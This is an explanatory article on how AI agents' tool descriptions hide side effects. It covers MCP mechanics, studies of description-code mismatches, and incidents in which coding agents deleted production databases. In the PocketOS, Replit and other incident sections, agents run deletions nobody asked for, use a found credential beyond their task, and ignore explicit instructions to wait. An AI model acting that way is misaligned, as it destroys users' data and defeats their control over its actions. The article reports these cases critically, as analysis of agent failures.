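# Tool descriptions that hide side effects from AI agents

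## How an AI model learns what a tool will do

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out tasks in other software. A tool is a function outside the model, such as "send email" or "delete volume", that another program runs when the model requests it. The model normally can't see the tool's code, so it relies on a tool description, which consists of a name, a sentence or two of text and a list of parameters. The developer who wrote the description often works for a different company from the one that runs the agent.

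A tool's description can include enough for a model to use the tool correctly but omit its side effects, such as permanently deleting data, costing money or affecting thousands of people. When an agent causes damage with such a tool, it is hard to tell from outside whether the agent had no way to know about the side effect, could have found out but didn't, or knew and acted anyway.

### One tool call, step by step

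Many developers now connect tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tool descriptions, describes MCP as the de facto standard. In MCP, a server offers the tools and runs them, while a client, such as a chat application or a coding assistant, connects the model to the server. The client passes the tool descriptions to the model, sends the model's calls to the server and may ask the user for approval. In an example from Hasan et al. (2026), a user asks for Apple's third-quarter income, and the agent has a tool named "get_financial_statement".

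The client first asks the server which tools it has. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers this exchange, specifies that the server answers with a list of definitions. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which states in machine-readable form each parameter's name, whether it takes text or a number, and whether a call must include it. The server's developer may also add annotations, which are optional labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Clients must not trust these labels unless they trust the server.

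Next the client puts these definitions into the model's context, the text that the model receives before it writes anything. The definitions reach the model only as part of this text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Define tools* that its interface combines the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context). A tool is therefore "also a piece of context" (Bousetouane, 2026, *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*), and the wording of its definition affects the model much as an instruction would.

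The model then writes a call, which in the Apple example consists of the tool's name and two arguments, the stock symbol "AAPL" and the type of statement wanted. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude decides when to call a tool from the user's request and the tool's description. It also has to fill in every required parameter, and it may guess one that the user has left out. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather without naming a place. The larger Opus models are more likely to ask where, while the Sonnet models may guess New York. That guess is harmless, but a deletion request with a guessed identifier could do a great deal of harm.

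So far nothing outside the conversation has changed, because the model has only produced text. Changes happen when the client sends the call to the server and the server's code runs. The Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", but it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the user the arguments before sending them. This safeguard is limited, because a user who sees only the tool's name and arguments knows no more about the consequences than the model does.

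Finally, the server returns a result, the client adds it to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. The result can show what the call did, but only after the call has run, and only to the extent that the developer built it to. The database tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* returns the number of rows that a statement changed and the number of bytes billed. For a mouse click, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* advises developers that a short text such as "OK" is enough.

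### What a short schema leaves open

Consider a tool that removes a volume. A volume is a unit of disk storage that a customer rents from a cloud provider, and a company might keep its whole customer database on one. An invented but quite ordinary definition would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "description": "Delete a volume.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
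      "volume_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the volume"
      }
    },
    "required": ["volume_id"]
  }
}
```

The definition is valid, and any current model could write a correct call from it. But a reader who has only this text cannot tell:

- whether anyone can recover the data afterwards, since the provider might erase it at once or hold it for thirty days;
- whether the backups go too, which depends on whether the provider keeps them apart from the volume;
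- who else uses the volume, since an identifier such as "vol_8c21" looks the same for an abandoned test and for a live shop;
- what the call costs, whether in fees or in the work of rebuilding whatever depended on the volume.

The word "delete" doesn't establish whether data can be recovered, even in HTTP, the standard that governs web requests. *DELETE* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines HTTP's DELETE method as a request to remove the association between an address and what the address currently provides. The stored data "might or might not be destroyed", and the server may or may not free the storage. A developer who builds a tool on such a request can accurately describe it as deletion without knowing whether the data will be destroyed or the storage freed.

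Published examples are hardly longer than the invented one. The documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, shows how to define a tool named "delete-user" with the description "Delete a user account" and a single parameter, the user ID. Unlike "delete_volume", the tool has a label that marks it as destructive, but a reader still cannot tell whether an administrator could restore the account or what happens to the user's files. Gaps like these mattered in practice when an AI agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS.

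### Side effects, irreversibility, reach and idempotence

Four terms make it possible to state precisely what is missing.

A side effect is any change that a call makes in the world beyond returning a result. If opening an email automatically sends a read receipt, that receipt is a side effect. An effect is irreversible if the caller cannot undo it, as when a colleague has already read a message. The reach of a call is the number of people, records or systems it affects, so "reply all" usually has a greater reach than "reply". A call is idempotent if making it several times has the same effect as making it once, like pressing the button for a lift that is already on its way.

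Whether an action is irreversible depends on the caller. A cloud provider's engineers may be able to restore a deleted volume from an internal copy, but an agent whose only tools are "create" and "delete" cannot. Nearly every call also has some side effect, if one counts everything. *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, points out that a server may write a log entry even for a read-only request. HTTP treats such a request as safe because the client did not ask for any change. Learning that a tool has side effects is therefore not very informative unless one also learns which ones.

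The other three properties vary independently, as some everyday actions show:

| Action | Can the caller undo it? | Reach | Same effect if repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a private file that has no backup | No | One person | Yes |
| Email a newsletter to every subscriber | No | Thousands of people | No, everyone gets it twice |
| Change the time zone of a company's shared calendar | Yes | The whole company | Yes |
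| Add milk to one's own shopping list | Yes | One person | No, it appears twice |

Deleting a file is the case most likely to mislead, because it is both idempotent and irreversible. A second call finds nothing left to remove, so calling twice has the same effect as calling once. HTTP's DELETE is also idempotent, but the standard leaves open whether the stored data survive, so a deletion may or may not be recoverable. Nuxt's example tool is labeled both "destructive" and "idempotent", which is not a contradiction.

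As MDN's *Idempotent* explains, a client that is unsure whether an idempotent request arrived can send it again, because the repetition does no harm if both copies arrive. Idempotence does not limit the harm done by the first call. The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes between the two requests. If a client sends a request to delete a file twice, and a colleague saves a new file under the same name between the two deletions, the second one destroys the new file.

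### Where the information gets lost

Someone usually knows, or could find out, what a deletion will destroy, but that information can be lost at several points before it reaches the model.

The developer who writes a tool's description may not know everything the tool will do. A server often just passes requests to another company's service, and that company decides how long to keep deleted data and where to store backups. Other facts differ between customers and change from week to week, such as whether a given storage volume holds an abandoned test or a live shop. A single description serves every customer, so it can't include these facts. The agent has to look them up, which it can only do if a tool lets it.

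A developer who knows about a tool's side effects may still leave them out of its description. The Model Context Protocol makes the description optional, and *From Docs to Descriptions* reports that descriptions often misrepresent or omit important parts of a tool's behaviour because the text is free-form and only loosely constrained. AI companies' advice to developers mostly focuses on tool performance rather than side effects. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance and asks for at least three or four sentences covering what the tool does, when to use it, what each parameter means, and any important caveats. Reversibility, cost and reach would fit under caveats, but the list does not name them, and its example of a caveat is information that the tool does not return. Anthropic's model description is thorough, but it is for a harmless tool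 that looks up stock prices.

OpenAI's advice is similar in this respect. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* has developers run a set of test prompts, record whether the right tool ran, and revise the description if the model picked the wrong one. A description that has gone through this process is good at getting the tool called at the right moment. The test would not expose a missing warning, because the model can pick the right tool without one. (The same guide does ask developers to set the "destructive" label properly, so OpenAI has not ignored the matter, but it has put it somewhere other than the description.)

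Some guidance does cover side effects. Bousetouane includes possible side effects among the things a well-designed tool definition should cover. The Model Context Protocol includes one such recommendation, for tools that create temporary objects such as a shopping basket. The description should state how long the server keeps them, for example "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity", so that the model can see this before it creates one. A developer could describe a deletion just as briefly: "Deletes the volume and all its backups at once; nobody can restore them."

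The client may not pass on to the model everything a developer has written about a tool, especially anything outside the description. The main fields that Anthropic lists for a tool definition are the name, description, input schema and optional input examples. None of these is for a label such as "destructive", so a client that receives one over MCP would have to copy it into the text for Claude to see it. Google Cloud says clients can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, which they can do without passing the labels to the model. Under MCP, clients should also pass a tool's own errors to the model, but they may withhold errors about the request itself.

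### Tools that can do almost anything

The discussion so far has assumed that each tool does one job. Some of the most useful tools are general-purpose, and even a full and honest description of such a tool would not be enough to determine what a given call will do.

The command line, or shell, is the plainest case. With Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the developer declares only a type and a name, and Claude fills in a "command" field with the command to run, which could list files or erase them. The schema is built into the model and developers cannot change it, so a warning about a particular folder has to go somewhere else, such as the system prompt. Anthropic leaves safety checks to the developer's application. It offers a sample filter that allows only a short list of commands, but describes it as a tripwire for obvious mistakes rather than real enforcement. For real enforcement, it recommends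 running the whole session in an isolated container or virtual machine.

Google Cloud's database tool "execute_sql" runs any query that BigQuery supports, and the examples in its description range from inserting one row to dropping an entire dataset. The tool is labeled destructive, not read-only, and not idempotent, whatever the query. Those labels fit a query that drops a dataset but not a simple lookup, so a client that asked for confirmation whenever a tool was labeled destructive would interrupt the user for every lookup. The definition is otherwise better than most. It states which project is billed for the query, recommends a separate read-only version of the tool where possible, and includes a "dryRun" option that checks a query without running it and reports details such as how many bytes it would process.

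When a model controls a computer with a mouse, even the tool call doesn't show what the action will do. Anthropic's computer use toolset has 17 tools, among them "left_click", which clicks at a given position. A click at [512, 742] might open a browser or confirm a payment, and the call would be identical, so the model can only infer the consequences from the screenshot. Claude can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. Because one turn may complete the whole procedure, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to check before each action rather than once per turn.

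Developers have a sound reason to build general tools even where specific ones would be possible, because a model has less trouble choosing when there are fewer tools. Anthropic advises developers to merge related operations into a single tool with an "action" parameter. Its example is three tools for opening, reviewing and merging a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. But merging a pull request changes the shared code, while opening one does not. The combined tool has one name and one set of labels for both actions, so the model is told about the difference in risk only if the developer spells it out in the tool's description.

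General tools have an advantage in that a model has usually seen many shell commands and database queries in training, so it knows without a description that "DROP TABLE" removes a table. But it cannot tell from this general knowledge whether a particular table has a backup or which other programs read from it. The one-line schema for "delete_volume" left the same questions open.

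## An AI agent's deletion of the PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and fleets. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent working on the company's systems deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it, though nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

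PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway replied on April 28 with a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two men agree on the order of events and mostly agree on how Railway's interface behaved. Neither post includes the agent's full log, so outsiders have to infer what the agent had read before it acted.

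### The token and the call

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key did not match what the system expected. Crane doesn't quote the error message. The agent could have reported the problem and stopped, but it set out to delete a Railway volume, apparently assuming that the volume belonged to staging.

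The agent needed an API token for that, a string of characters that programs use like a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. The agent could not have learned from the string itself what the token was for or what it could do, although the file around it may have contained some hint.

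Railway had documented the token's authority, but not where Crane would have seen it. Months before the incident, Railway's *Use the Public API* warned that a personal token "will have access to all your resources" and told customers not to share it. Crane says that the screen where he created the token gave no such warning, and that he would never have stored the token had he known how much access it gave. Abdelwahab largely concedes this. He writes that narrower tokens existed, but that the process didn't make it obvious which one to pick, and the easiest way to create a token gave it the broadest access.

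Crane's further claim that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything, goes too far. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for a single environment within one project, and a token confined to staging should not have reached production. But none of the three types restricts which operations a token can perform, so a customer could not create one that could change domains but not volumes. If the domains belonged to production services, even the narrowest suitable token might have been enough to delete the database. Customers had wanted finer control. In a forum thread that mariocodesforfun started to ask about read-only access, another customer wanted read-only tokens specifically for work with AI agents.

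With the token in hand, the agent sent this instruction, in which the volume's identifier appears here in shortened form:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API uses the query language GraphQL, in which a "mutation" is a request that changes something. The server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation or warning that the volume held production data. According to Crane, the whole process took nine seconds.

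The agent sent the request from a command line, not through an MCP tool whose description left out a warning. Whatever it knew about "volumeDelete" therefore came from its training, files in the project or documentation it had looked up.

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* makes clear that deletion is permanent. Its entire entry on deletion reads: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The same page describes a query that returns details of a "volume instance", which it defines as a volume in a specific environment. Making that one harmless request first would probably have shown the agent whether it was about to affect staging or production.

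The definition also suggests that one volume can exist in several environments, but the agent specified only a volume in its call. It may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or it may have chosen a volume that both environments shared, expecting to delete only the staging part. Abdelwahab calls it simply a production volume, and Crane doesn't settle the question either. If the volume was shared, more of the fault would lie with the interface, because the call gave the agent no way to limit the deletion to staging.

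### The grace period and the backups

A customer who knew Railway's dashboard had good reason to think that a deleted volume could be recovered, because Railway waits 48 hours before destroying the data when someone deletes a volume there. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab had advertised this grace period for volumes without naming the API as an exception. Readers could learn only from the sample code and its notes that Railway's software deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay.

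Railway's staff knew about the exception. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer lost production data through the same "volumeDelete" call. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) explains that two volumes were attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting, and that the attempt to remove one deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48 hours apply only to the dashboard. It is therefore hard to understand why Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded to the news from PocketOS, by Crane's account, with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

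The April 13 case also bears on how much AI is to blame. Abdelwahab argues that a human knows the difference between staging and production even when the API treats them alike, and that an agent often doesn't. But the customer in the forum thread describes the deletion in the first person and mentions no agent. If the customer made the mistake by hand, an interface that identifies volumes by strings of letters and digits is dangerous for people too.

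Railway kept the backups with the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Railway's *Backups* includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in a list of caveats at the bottom of the page, between a note about stale size figures and a note about where customers can restore a backup. Crane quoted the line in his post the day after the deletion, so the fact was public, but the API page doesn't mention it beside the deletion call. A reader had to combine the two pages to learn that one call would destroy both the data and the backups.

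At least one customer had done so. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a user named tlonny worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too. Crane says this information was "buried", which is fair, but he was also relying on a backup feature whose limits he could have checked. PocketOS's newest backup held elsewhere was three months old.

An agent that reads a tool description carefully could still make this mistake. Glama's *volume_delete*, a listing for a third-party MCP server that works with Railway, describes a tool for the same deletion and recommends using "volume_backup" first. If "volume_backup" creates an ordinary Railway volume backup, an agent that followed this advice would then delete the new backup along with the volume. The PocketOS agent did not use this tool.

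### How much data PocketOS lost

Press reports gave conflicting accounts of the damage mainly because Crane published his post before Railway recovered the data. On April 25 he wrote that three months of reservations and new customer accounts were gone. PocketOS was running on its old backup, and he had spent the day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

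The data was restored soon afterwards, as both sides confirm in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News. Crane told ABC that Cooper "got our data restored within 30 minutes" once Cooper learned of the problem, and Cooper gave the same figure. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the restoration "apparently" complete. No outside party has published a check of the records, but Crane had every reason to complain if much was still missing. PocketOS most likely lost access to three months of data for about two days and then got it back. Articles that report the three months as a lasting loss are repeating Crane's first post.

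The agent and PocketOS therefore couldn't reverse the deletion, but Railway could. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which backups Railway's engineers used to recover the data. He mentions "disaster backups", which the company stores at another site for every customer, but he also writes that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The employee who answered the customer on April 13 didn't mention disaster backups, and the thread records no recovery.

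### Whose fault it was

In his statement to ABC, Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that someone had granted a token with full permissions and that called a "legacy endpoint", an old access point without the delay. Parts of this account are accurate. The agent chose deletion on its own and used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS had also left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read.

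The rest of the statement is weaker. Nobody granted the token to the agent, which by Abdelwahab's account found it on the user's machine. The word "legacy" also suggests a forgotten part of the system, but less than two weeks earlier Railway's employee had described immediate deletion as the API's documented behavior. Abdelwahab himself says the API had always worked this way for automated scripts, running a command if it came with a valid token.

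Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup design. He is persuasive about the missing confirmation and the location of the backups. He notes that Cursor's documentation promises guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, and that the company advises having a human approve privileged operations, but neither safeguard stopped this command. However, he doesn't mention whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking him, which matters a good deal for judging the tool. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

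Railway changed its API within days. It now delays all volume deletions by 48 hours, however they are requested, and the delay also covers backups. The company also promised to show more clearly what each token can do when a customer creates one, and it now advises customers to choose the narrowest token that does the job. Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails in response, but the two policies it offered at the time restrict public web addresses and public network connections, so neither would have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab also claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's own MCP server because the server offers only predefined tools, but a predefined tool can still delete the wrong thing.

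In August 2026 a customer reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API returned "true" for a deletion request but the volume remained in place. The 48-hour deletion delay would explain this, but the caller can't learn about the delay from that response. An agent might conclude that the call had failed and try something more drastic.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote several paragraphs accusing itself, which the press quoted widely. The agent said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the text as proof of what went wrong, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing."

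The agent's confession is weak evidence of its reasoning before the deletion. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in its context. When the agent wrote the confession, its context held the rules, the call, news of the deletion and a question from the founder, so an apology listing broken rules was a very natural continuation. The model had no record of its earlier reasoning unless that reasoning was still in the context, and even then its explanation might not have matched the record. The words "I guessed" imply that the agent had considered which environment the deletion would affect, but it could have written the same confession without ever having considered the question.

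Some of its claims can be checked against other evidence. Crane confirms that nobody requested a deletion, and he says the rules quoted in the text are consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules. The agent's log would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation during the task. The rule against destructive actions, as the agent reproduced it, forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Deleting a cloud volume plainly goes against the spirit of that rule, but the wording does not cover it.

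Abdelwahab's diagnosis is that agents drift in how they interpret a task and have no real sense of how far the damage can spread. This is a reasonable guess from outside, but it has a similar weakness because he offers no trace of the agent's reasoning to support it.

### What the agents could have known

Since the agent's own explanation can't settle what it knew, a better test is to ask what information was available to it and where. For PocketOS the answer differs from one fact to the next:

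| Fact | Where the agent could have found it | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| The API deletes at once and permanently | The API documentation | Disclosed, apparently unread |
| The backups go with the volume | A caveat on a separate page | Disclosed, apparently unread |
| The volume held production data | Probably through one query to the same API | Available, apparently not looked up |
| The dashboard's 48-hour delay did not apply | No plain statement beside the advertised grace period | Poorly disclosed |
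| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The conversation with the user | Known and ignored |

The incident belongs under "disclosed but unread". The agent was missing important facts, but it could have found nearly all of them in a minute or two. It had reason to look, because it was about to delete something nobody had mentioned, using a credential from an unrelated file. Going ahead without checking, despite these signs of serious risk, was reckless. A fuller description of "volumeDelete" would have helped only if the agent had seen it before making the call, and it would not have given the agent the permission it lacked.

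A deletion by Replit's AI coding agent looks more like a case of "known and ignored". In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and posting about the experiment. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period in which a team allows no changes. When questioned, the agent admitted to running unauthorized commands against explicit instructions to wait for human approval, and it claimed to have "panicked" when its queries came back empty. The agent produced the claim of panic after the fact, like the PocketOS confession, and it deserves as little weight. The classification depends on whether the freeze and the instructions were in the agent's context when it acted. If they were, the agent had all the information it needed to stop, regardless of what the database tool's description left out.

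Crane describes an even clearer example from December 2025, in which a Cursor agent deleted files and shut down running programs. The user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction before running further commands. That acknowledgement is far better evidence than a later confession would be, because it shows that the agent had the instruction in its context at the time. Crane was collecting examples against Cursor, so his summary calls for some caution. But he reports that a member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from making changes. The software around the model had therefore failed as well.

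A July 2026 deletion by a newer model resembles PocketOS more closely. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame", as the AI reported its own mistake), describes how Claude Opus 5 deleted a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test one. Only part of the data could be restored from backups, so the lasting loss may well have been worse than at PocketOS. Antipov draws a lesson about the danger of unlimited access rights. This case, too, most plausibly counts as "disclosed but unread", because a production database normally has its own address or name that an agent can check. But if the developer had not labeled the two databases clearly enough for the agent to tell them apart, the difference was undisclosed.

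None of these cases is a clear example of an undisclosed effect, partly because they are all deletions, and an agent knows the basic effect of a deletion without a description. The PocketOS agent seems not to have known which data it was deleting or what else would be deleted with it. Press coverage also favors dramatic stories in which an AI appears to defy its owner. An agent that runs up a large bill because nobody documented the price of a call is less likely to make the news, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often information about a tool's effects is missing altogether.

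## What tool descriptions leave out and how often

Researchers have begun to check tool descriptions in bulk for these gaps. The headline figures from four 2026 studies range from about 10% to 97%, mainly because the studies counted different things.

A tool description can be false, or true but incomplete. A description is false if it says the tool asks for the user's approval and the code never does. "Delete a volume" is true but incomplete if the call also removes the backups. Comparing the text with the code is enough to find a false description, but finding an incomplete one also requires deciding what the developer should have mentioned, and the standard for that differs from study to study.

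### Undeclared side effects

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, made the most careful count so far. Description–code inconsistency is a difference between what a model can learn from a tool's name, schema and text and what the tool's code does. In their definition, a tool is inconsistent if

$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

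Here Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for the set of its effects on its surroundings. "Claim" refers to the description and "act" to the code. The function must match the description exactly, so overstating what the tool does is as much an error as leaving something out. The effects only have to fall within those the developer disclosed, so a developer who also listed dangers that never occur would still pass.

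The researchers illustrate the functional errors with a tool that searches for files. Its developer may overclaim by writing that it also searches cloud storage when the code searches only the local disk, or may leave a function undeclared by omitting a cloud search that the code does perform. The code may do something else entirely, such as deleting the file. Or the description may be too vague to test, like "Process local files."

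Undeclared side effects are different, because the tool does its advertised job and something else happens as well. Shi and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- state mutation, a lasting change, as when the search tool also opens the folder's permissions to every user of the machine;
- resource overconsumption, as when it builds an index of the whole disk before a simple search;
- data leakage, as when it uploads the user's search terms to a remote server.

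Developers can add such effects with good intentions. One of the paper's examples is a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. A developer might add these functions to improve recommendations and never think to disclose them.

### How DCIChecker compares text with code

To find such cases in bulk, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which analyzes a server's source code without running its tools. For each tool, the program collects the description that the model would receive, the function that a call starts, the helper functions it uses (down to three levels), and any sensitive operations, such as network requests or file deletions.

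Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then compares the description with the code. Its answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, so DCIChecker prompts it once to ask whether the two are consistent and once to ask whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even if only on the type of error, DCIChecker prompts the model a third time to weigh both arguments and decide.

The researchers tested this on 400 real tools that they had labeled by hand. With only the first prompt, the model found 47% of the inconsistent tools. With only the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure found 97%, and 4% of its flags were wrong. It needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools, so consistency is often hard to judge.

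The 97% is too high an estimate for the whole dataset. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools and passed the other half, and the researchers found five errors among the 200 it had passed. In the full dataset, passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. At the same error rate, DCIChecker would have missed roughly 380 inconsistent tools there and caught about 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on five cases, but the published rates of inconsistency are probably a little low.

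### One tool in ten, and one in forty

Shi and colleagues applied DCIChecker to 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python MCP servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

Another 2,170 tools had no description for DCIChecker to check, so they do not count as inconsistent. Adding them to the flagged tools brings the share with a wrong or missing description to about 21%.

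Most of the flagged tools had functional errors. Overclaiming alone accounted for 35.4% of them. Undeclared side effects were the main error in 24.8% of flagged tools, or about 470 tools, which is one in forty of the whole set. That count leaves out tools with undeclared side effects if the researchers classified their main error as functional.

More importantly, one in forty is low because the prompts tell the model to look for permanent changes "when description implies read-only," although the formal definition covers any undisclosed effect. The description "Delete a volume" does not suggest a read-only tool. If the call also deleted the backups, the model might still flag the tool as having an undeclared function, but the extra deletion would not fit the prompts' definition of state mutation. The figure is therefore best read as the share of tools with a hidden effect that the description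 gives no reason to expect. It is a poor measure of how many openly destructive tools do more damage than a reader would expect.

### MCPDiFF and the 13% figure

Four months earlier, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Don't believe everything you read* that about 13% of 10,240 MCP servers had substantial mismatches between their documentation and code. Their program, MCPDiFF, traces which functions call which others in a server's code, then has a language model summarize what each chain of functions does and what the project's documentation says. It converts the summaries into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings, and uses them to calculate how much of the code's behavior the documentation covers.

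| Share of the code's behavior that the documentation covers | Servers |
|---|---|
| All of it | 5,303 |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Less than 40% | 314 |

The 13% figure combines the last two rows, which total 13.6%. The 80% cutoff is a choice, and a stricter standard could count all 48% of servers that had some undocumented behavior. The combined share also varies by source. It was 22% on the marketplace mcpmarket and 11% on mcp_world.

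Li and colleagues took the documentation for this figure from each project's README, the page that introduces it to human readers, and its manifest, a file of basic facts about the software. A model usually sees neither, so the figure isn't quite a measurement of tool descriptions. A tool could have an excellent description and still count against its server because the README doesn't mention the tool. The figure is a better guide to what a person can learn before installing a server than to what the agent knows when it makes a call.

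MCPDiFF also does not check for overclaiming, by design, because the researchers were looking for hidden behavior. They report no check of its results against human judgment. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the program from its published description and tried it on 197 real tools with known inconsistencies, where it found 90. On 120 artificial cases of undeclared side effects, it found 66, including nearly all the data leaks but only two of the 40 cases of resource overconsumption. This comparison favors DCIChecker, since DCIChecker had flagged most of the 197 tools, and some of the errors were overclaims that MCPDiFF was never meant to find. Still, the results suggest that MCPDiFF misses a good deal.

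Li and colleagues write about how mismatches shape agents' "mental models" and decisions, but they ran no agents and list this effect as an open question. Shi and colleagues didn't run the tools against live systems, so their account of the possible harm comes from reading code. Neither study shows how often a gap in a description leads an agent to do something it would otherwise have avoided.

### "Smelly" descriptions and what happened when researchers expanded them

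Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*. They found at least one "smell" in the descriptions of 97.1% of 856 tools from 103 servers. In software engineering, a smell is a sign of poor quality that isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers drew up six criteria from Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources. Three small language models scored every description from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and an average below 3 counted as a smell.

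| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limitations not stated | 89.8% |
| No adequate guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameters poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

Companies' official servers did not do better than volunteers' servers by a statistically significant margin. The three models' ratings agreed well on most criteria but only moderately on examples.

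The first row covers whether descriptions state a tool's limitations, which Hasan and colleagues define as constraints and cases where the tool may fail. Their example is a calculator that handles only two decimal places. A description could score full marks without saying whether anyone can undo the action, so the row doesn't show that nine out of ten descriptions omit the risks. The standard is also demanding, since a clear one-sentence description of a simple tool can fail for having no examples. And because the models read only the descriptions, not the code, a well-written false description would pass.

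The researchers also tested whether better text helps. They had GPT-4.1-mini expand the descriptions for a benchmark of 231 tasks, in areas such as finance, navigation and web search, and gave the expanded versions to four models:

| Model | Tasks completed, original text | Tasks completed, expanded text | Average steps, original text | Average steps, expanded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
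| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. Results got worse in four of the 24 combinations of model and task area.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues took the scores with the original text from the benchmark's publication. They ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next. They also replaced the benchmark's web search tool. Two of the four declines were in web search, for models whose original-text scores came from the old tool, so the change of tool may partly explain them. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since been released.

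Longer descriptions were not always better. GPT-4.1 completed the most finance tasks (67.5%) when the description contained only the tool's purpose and guidelines, compared with 57.5% when it included everything. One useful guideline was to set the end date a day later than expected. The limitations added for the same tool included a muddled remark about a contradiction that "requires disambiguation." A developer who wants to warn a model should probably write one definite sentence.

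The expanded descriptions would not have revealed many hidden effects. GPT-4.1-mini worked from the original text, the schema and logs of a few trial calls, and the log of a successful call doesn't show whether the action can be reversed. The benchmark also scored task completion and did not measure whether agents avoided damage.

### The only direct count of missing side effects

*From Docs to Descriptions*, which covers 10,831 servers, is the only one of the four studies with a category named "missing side effects," which contains 773 cases. A separate category, "undeclared behavior," contains 931. The two are hard to separate, since a tool whose description omits a database write could fit either.

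These counts are hard to turn into a rate because *From Docs to Descriptions* sometimes presents them as numbers of servers and sometimes as numbers of tools. The 773 make up 7% of the sample if they are servers, but a smaller share if they are tools, because many servers offer several tools. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The category also does not separate harmless log entries from permanent deletions.

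The four studies differ in which errors they could have found at all:

| Study | What it examined | Can it find false descriptions? | Can it find omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
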